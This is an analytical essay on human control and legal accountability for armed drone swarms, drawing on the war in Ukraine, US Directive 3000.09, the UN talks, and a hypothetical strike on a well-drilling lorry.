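Most of the practical evidence about lost links comes from the war in Ukraine, and it mainly concerns single drones rather than swarms. In 2024, Max Makarchuk, AI lead at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, said his organisation was already planning for "no connection on the front line" between pilot and drone. The Kyiv Post reported that most units at the time hit their targets with 30 to 50% of their small piloted drones, and new pilots with as few as 10%.

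Armies can respond by protecting the link or by reducing the need for it. Russia and Ukraine have both protected it by attaching drones to their pilots with long fibre-optic cables, which have no radio signal to jam. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that both had turned to cables while their AI guidance was still unreliable. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that cable-guided drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%.

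Much of the response to jamming has kept pilots involved by connecting them to the drone with a cable, which lets them watch and correct it all the way to the target. Cables would be difficult to use with a swarm, though, because each drone would trail its own.

The other response is to let software fly the last part of the route. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that a person had to select the target before the software could fly the final 100 to 1,000 metres. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a similar system in October 2026. A pilot selects a target, the drone locks on to it, and the software flies the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units use this drone.

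A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers these distances in 5 to 50 seconds. A person has still chosen the target, but may be unable to call off the attack if something changes during that time. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from early 2024 in which a Russian drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. In a crowded street, the same error could have killed people nobody had chosen to attack.

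Software can also affect the choice of target. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quote a pilot who said that the guidance system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and could adjust the pilot's aiming point from two or three kilometres away. This is useful if the software picks the vehicle the pilot meant, but if two vehicles are close together, it may not be obvious which one the pilot chose.

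Ukraine maintains that a human must make any decision to strike. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), published in a Norwegian technology magazine in June, found that people still flew the drones by hand until they were near the target. It added that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily.

Russia seems to have gone further. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist observed a group of six Russian drones that reportedly chose their own targets and needed no operator to authorise the strike. The Institute for the Study of War says Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

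An "autonomous" drone may search for its own target, or it may only navigate to one that a person chose before launch. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". Good evidence shows that software now finishes many attacks after a person has chosen the target, but the evidence on how often software chooses the target is weaker.

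A rule requiring human approval can also remain in force after people have lost the ability to follow it properly. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* warns that this can happen when there are more targets than an operator can review and events move faster than a person can react. Jamming makes the problem worse because it leaves the operator with less time to decide before the link fails and poorer information to base the decision on.

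### Whether a machine should be able to finish alone

Some people conclude from the war in Ukraine that machines must be able to finish their missions without a person. An article in War on the Rocks argues that if an army can't count on a stable link, its only option is to give the machine "enough onboard intelligence to fend for itself". The practical case is strong, because an enemy could otherwise defeat an expensive swarm with a cheap jammer. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that drones that navigate autonomously are three to four times more likely to succeed in a strike.

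But "the only option" leaves out cables, and a swarm can also wait or go home. The higher success rate shows that more drones reach a target, but it doesn't measure how often the software would choose the right one. "Finish" could mean that a swarm that has lost contact completes its photographs of a road, completes an attack on a vehicle that a person has chosen, or looks for another vehicle to attack. Jamming is a persuasive reason to let the swarm complete the photographs and a fairly persuasive reason to let it attack the chosen vehicle, but a much weaker reason to let it pick a new one.

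The opposite conclusion is that nobody should use force where the weapon can't communicate with a person. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that targeting missions in particular may require communication with an operator for legal, political or operational reasons. An operator still in contact can react to civilians near the target, such as a family beside a truck, and can stop the whole swarm after one mistake.

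Taken literally, this rule would be very strict. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, yet few people would say that a gunner has no control over where to aim it. The rule would also give the enemy a reason to jam, since a unit with a good enough jammer would be safe from every drone that followed the rule. An army that expected to lose battles this way would be tempted to drop the rule during a war, with little time to test a replacement.

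A better test is how much can change between a person's last informed decision and the use of force. Very little usually changes in the 20 seconds after a person chooses a vehicle on open ground, but almost everything could change while a swarm searches a town for an hour without contact. This test favours letting machines complete an attack that a person has approved, within a short time and a small area, but requiring contact before they choose another target. Ukraine's stated policy is close to this.

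Applying the test to a swarm takes more care because the drones may still be able to communicate with one another after they lose contact with the person. If a commander has approved attacks on five vehicles and one drone crashes, another could take over its target without widening the approval. If the drones find a sixth, identical-looking vehicle, they should record it and leave it alone until somebody answers. The army will lose some opportunities by waiting, and an enemy may jam early to prevent any approval at all. That seems acceptable in a town. It is harder to accept for a ship under attack on an empty sea, where waiting could get the crew killed and there may be nobody else nearby to hit by mistake.

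## Who decides on the use of force and who answers for it

The law of war binds states and people, not swarms. If thirty drones attack the wrong vehicle, investigators have to work out who made the decisions behind the attack and whether each of them followed the law.

### Duties before and during an attack

The main rules are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

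Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. A lorry carrying shells is a lawful target, but one carrying water to a village isn't. If attackers are in doubt about a person, or about something normally civilian such as a house, they have to presume the target is civilian.

Proportionality matters when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. The attacker must not go ahead if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law has no formula for comparing the two, so someone has to weigh, for example, the advantage of destroying a rocket launcher against the expected harm to the family in the house beside it.

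Precaution is the duty to do everything feasible to check the target and limit the harm. It continues after launch, because attackers must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

Swarms make precautions especially difficult. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) explains that legal advisers ordinarily check an attack before launch, and the pilot or drone operator checks again just before striking. A swarm's operator may struggle with the second check because images arrive late, bandwidth is limited and the drones carry simple sensors. The legal advice is also less useful if the swarm makes its own plan after launch, since the adviser never saw that plan. Verbruggen also worries about drones that come down with live explosives on board and kill civilians later. Other weapons also leave duds, but planners expect a swarm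 to lose some of its drones.

None of these duties explicitly requires a person to approve each attack, but they do require judgments. States disagree about whether a person must be able to make those judgments at the moment of the attack or can make them in advance.

### Meaningful control or appropriate judgment

Many states and campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control" over weapons. The phrase caught on after the British campaign group Article 36 put it forward in 2013. Verbruggen found writers using it in several ways. Some mean that a person is in or on the loop, and others mean the points in an attack where a person can step in. Lawyers may mean a way to keep somebody legally responsible, and engineers may mean a design principle. For example, an operator with two seconds to veto each strike would be on the loop, and a court might hold them responsible, but few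 people would call their control meaningful.

Russia has objected that the phrase "meaningful human control" politicises the UN talks, and the United States has called it divisive. The American alternative is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association both complained that the Pentagon had used these words for a decade without making them clear. The US government had argued in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that the appropriate level differs between weapons, missions and places. That is reasonable, since a swarm defending a ship from missiles can't wait as long for a human decision as one searching a town. But somebody still has to set the level for each case, and the American wording gives them little guidance.

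The same mission can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on whether the rule requires human judgment or human control. Suppose an officer studies a valley for a day, writes a careful list of targets, launches a swarm and then loses contact with it. The officer has exercised considerable judgment but no longer has any control. A tired operator who can stop every drone but approves each strike at a glance has control but exercises hardly any judgment. By 2025 the working draft in the UN talks had combined the two ideas as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", though this wording does not fully settle the disagreement.

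### The rules in December 2026

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of judgment (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*, 2023). The people who authorise or operate these weapons must follow the law of war (Department of Defense, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*). The policy does not ban weapons that choose their own targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

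The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the difference is who judges the target. For a swarm, that could depend on how an officer words the order. Drones would probably count as semi-autonomous if the officer sent them to destroy five launchers already marked on a map, but they would be autonomous if told to destroy any launcher they found.

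The 2023 text may not last. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, described the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of the previous administration's limits on military AI. A week after the memorandum appeared, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would protect troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Anyone applying the directive should check for a version later than January 2023.

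The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the panel's vote in July, though a panel's approval is only an early step towards a law.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) reported before their November 2026 conference in Geneva that they were due to consider what could form the basis of a future agreement. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

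On 21 November, nations at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to two more years of talks and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement changes nothing for an officer planning a mission this winter. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty.

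Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote in 2020 that governments had discussed swarms only marginally in these talks, and that the debate mostly assumed one operator with one weapon or a few. Rules based on that assumption would be hard to apply to a swarm. If a rule says a person must control "the weapon", an army could argue that the whole swarm is the weapon and one order covers it, while a critic could argue that each armed drone is a weapon and needs its own decision. The choice between a commander, a teammate and a consulted bystander depends a good deal on which reading is accepted.

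### A drilling lorry that looks like a rocket launcher

Suppose thirty armed drones are searching a valley for rocket launchers, which the enemy mounts on ordinary lorries. A village has hired a lorry with a drilling rig to sink a well, and the rig's steel pipes lie in a rack along the back. A drone marks the lorry as a launcher with a score of 0.97. Two more drones classify it the same way, which adds little evidence because they run the same recognition software, and that software mistakes the pipes for a launcher every time. The swarm assigns one drone to attack. The drone will start its final dive 60 seconds after the first mark, and nobody can call it off once the dive begins.

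An outside commander sees a launcher icon after 5 seconds. Opening the picture and studying it takes 25 seconds, telling the operator to stop takes 5, and the order takes another 5 to reach the drone. The order therefore arrives after 40 seconds, in time to save the lorry, if the commander looks at it straight away. If another launcher icon appears at the same moment and the commander checks that one first, the order arrives after 65 seconds, which is too late.

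The picture may not be conclusive either, because pipes in a rack look much like launch tubes from above. But the commander may have information that no drone has. An aid agency might have told the army about the well last week, or the map might show that the lorry drove out of the village. An inquiry would ask whether the commander had this information, or could reasonably have got it, and what they did with it. A commander who had no time to look would have a decent defence for those 60 seconds, but a much weaker one if they had agreed beforehand to let attacks proceed unless somebody objected within a minute.

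A soldier serving as a teammate within the swarm, 150 metres from the lorry, can see workers stacking pipes and children queuing with water cans. No one else in the case has better evidence. If the swarm sends the targets it marks to the soldier's handset, the soldier could read the alert, look up and send a warning within 15 seconds. Without the alert, the soldier has no reason to connect the lorry with a drone overhead until the drone dives.

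The warning's effect depends on the swarm's rules. If the swarm decides by voting, three drones with the same faulty software could outvote the one soldier who can see the children. A soldier's report that a target is civilian should therefore block the attack until someone with authority has reviewed it. A soldier who had that power, saw the children and did nothing would have to answer for it. A soldier whose report counted as only one vote would have little to answer for, though the army might still point out that a human had been present.

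A consulted bystander would probably never hear about the lorry, because the drone's confidence would be too high to trigger a request for guidance. The bystander would have had no chance to intervene, so it would be hard to hold them responsible for more than accepting the job.

If the rules require the drone to ask before every attack, the officer consulted as a bystander receives a still picture of the lorry, labelled "launcher", and a request for permission. The officer may have other questions to answer first. During that delay, the drone holds fire if it treats silence as refusal but attacks the lorry if it treats silence as consent. When the officer does answer, they may well approve the attack because the picture is convincing, even though the label is wrong. The log would then name the officer as the person who approved the attack. That would make them look more responsible than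 anyone else, although they had seen only one picture of a valley they had not been watching.

Quite possibly, no court would convict any of the three. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and each of them either thought the lorry was a launcher or did not know about it. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent their forces' crimes, but software can't commit a crime, so that rule doesn't fit a machine's mistake well. Military law can punish negligence, and the state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation.

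Human control of a weapon doesn't guarantee a better outcome. On 29 August 2021, American forces in Kabul followed a Toyota for about eight hours, decided that its driver was preparing an attack, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People made that decision, and they had hours to watch a single vehicle. An Air Force investigation found mistakes but no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Swarms should therefore be compared with a system in which people sometimes aren't held accountable for wrong strikes. It could still be harder to hold someone accountable for a swarm's mistakes, because more of the reasoning takes place in software and fewer people see it.

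### Control along the chain of command

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli think the debate focuses too much on the moment when someone selects or attacks a target. Armies spread control over many people. Strategic commanders turn political aims into military objectives and limit the means that can be used, operational commanders turn the objectives into tasks, and tactical commanders direct the units that carry them out. Each decision narrows the choices available to people later in the process. For example, a staff officer who proposes one target and leaves out others influences what the commander approves.

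Several people could have saved the drilling lorry before the drones took off.

| Person | Possible mistake | What they could answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Trained the software on many launchers and few civilian lorries | Careless design, or hiding a known fault |
| Tester or legal reviewer | Accepted the software without trying it on similar civilian vehicles | Approving a weapon without adequate evidence |
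| Intelligence officer | Left the new well off the map | Failing to pass on information |
| Officer who approved the mission | Allowed attacks to proceed after 60 seconds unless somebody objected | Sending the swarm without a workable way to stop it |

These people had weeks or months, while the commander had less than a minute. In my example, the officer who approved the mission has the most to answer for, at least if they knew how many marks the commander would receive, because they could have refused the mission or changed its rules.

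Designers, by contrast, rarely face a court. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* shields military contractors from many lawsuits over a design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. This protection makes sense for a helicopter part that the government understood and asked for, but less sense for recognition software whose faults neither side may discover until the drones misidentify something such as a drilling rig.

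Control early in the chain also achieves little if nobody exercises it. Verbruggen notes that states must review new weapons for legality but that many lack adequate procedures. The United States has more procedures than most but still has gaps. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing responsible military AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that a congressional watchdog found that AI weapons projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition, the function that fails in the case of the lorry.

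Another objection is that with a long chain of people involved, each can blame someone or something else. The designer can blame the testing, the tester can blame the map, and the commander can blame the software. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli accurately describe how armies make decisions, but that doesn't settle who should answer for those decisions. An army could reduce the problem by naming one officer before launch to answer for the whole mission, while the others answer for their own parts. That officer should be senior enough to refuse the mission.

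### How much control a swarm allows

Verbruggen doubts that any arrangement of people can fully make up for how a swarm works, because an operator often has to influence the group indirectly, through its individual robots.

Testing is similarly limited, because checking that each robot meets its specification does not prove that the group will behave properly. Most tests take place in simulations or controlled laboratories, without the noise and weather that make group behaviour hard to predict. Errors are also hard to reproduce. After an attack on the drilling lorry, investigators might rerun the mission and see the swarm drive past the lorry without marking it. Some researchers whom Verbruggen cites doubt that an operator could reliably abort a mission once such a swarm began to act dangerously.

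This argument applies mainly to swarms that depend on emergent behaviour, as Verbruggen says. An army can choose a more centralized swarm, or it can let the drones coordinate their search freely while keeping the release of weapons under a simple rule that engineers can test on each drone, such as "never fire without a valid approval". The second option separates the unpredictable search from the release of weapons fairly well, but it does not help if the person giving approval relies on information from that search.

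Verbruggen also suggests logging every decision. An inquiry could then use the records from thirty drones to see which one marked the lorry, what the others reported and when each person saw it. The records might not explain why the software mistook pipes for launch tubes, but they would at least make it harder to blame whoever happened to be at the screen.

### Judgment made in advance

An officer who allows attacks only on a particular kind of launcher, in one valley and before noon, has already exercised judgment about the use of force. This gives armies a good answer to people who insist on a human decision at the last moment. The American phrase requires human judgment but doesn't specify when a person must exercise it, so judgment exercised in advance can satisfy it.

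The officer's share of the judgment depends on who wrote the criteria. Verbruggen contrasts two American air defence systems. Commanders of ships with the Aegis system write a doctrine for each mission that limits how the system may operate, and someone must insert a physical key before it can fire. Operators of the Patriot system choose between modes that its designers programmed. Some people therefore argue that Aegis carries out the commander's intent and Patriot the designers'. Most swarms with a playbook would be closer to Patriot, because an officer who picks "attack launchers" from a menu decides to use force, but engineers have already decided what counts as a launcher.

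Judging targets in advance works best when they have a signature that no civilian object shares, such as a military radar transmitting on a known frequency. It works badly for lorries, which civilians also use. It also handles distinction better than proportionality, because civilians, such as children carrying water cans, may arrive after the officer has written the criteria. The officer could add a rule against attacking when anyone is within 50 metres of the target, since software can probably count people more easily than it can judge what they are doing. But the drones would then hold fire on some lawful targets, including any launcher with its crew beside it.

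This defence is therefore strong when the target is a radar on an empty ridge but weak when it is a vehicle near a village. A definition of "appropriate" that distinguished these cases would be more useful than a general promise of human judgment.

### Law for the whole group

Hälterlein argues that if the human in a swarm is one node in a network, there may be no individual in control for the law to identify, so the law should instead address the group that the humans and machines form together.

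This fits some of the facts about the lorry. The software's error, the well missing from the map, the one-minute rule and the number of icons on the screen combined to cause the attack. Changing any of these might have prevented it, and an inquiry into the commander alone would miss most of them. CSIS reaches a related position from a very different starting point. It wants the Pentagon to treat the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system.

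Holding a network responsible is difficult because a court can't imprison it. If the group is responsible, its members may all go free, which would benefit the most powerful of them most. Defenders of the idea can reply that law already deals with groups. States pay compensation for what their armies do, and courts fine companies without first finding one guilty employee. Courts can still try individuals in both cases.

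Hälterlein's proposal is more convincing for approving and investigating swarms than for assigning guilt. Reviewers could test a swarm together with its crew, screens and radio links, and withdraw approval if the army halved the crew. After a wrong strike, individuals would still answer for what they had done, but investigators could look for causes throughout the group before anyone decided whom to punish, much as air accident investigators do.

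### The overseer in name only

When an automated system fails, the nearest human is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for the system as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Verbruggen argues that people must be fully accountable for what swarms do, but that it may be unfair to put that burden on an operator who is struggling to control one. An American defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". How fair that is depends on how an army divides responsibility between the operator and the chain of command.

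A person in any of the three roles can become an overseer of this kind. The commander may have more icons on the screen than they can open, the teammate may have a handset but no power to veto, and the bystander may have approved a picture with a misleading label. The bystander is probably the most exposed to blame, because they may have signed an approval when they had little chance to refuse.

When a person lacked real control over an attack, responsibility should move to whoever created the situation. If an officer assigned one person to approve the attacks of eighty drones, with six seconds to decide on each, the officer should answer for the approvals. The person at the screen should answer only for what they could reasonably have done in six seconds. Simply excusing anybody who lacked control would be fair to the individual, but it could leave nobody responsible and would reward an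 army for giving its operators bad equipment.

Before a mission, exercises with planted errors can show whether an overseer has real control. If trainers include 20 civilian vehicles among 400 requests and the person approves all 400, the approval is a formality. The army should then reduce the number of drones or give the person more time. If it sends the swarm without doing either, the officer who decided to send it should sign the approvals.
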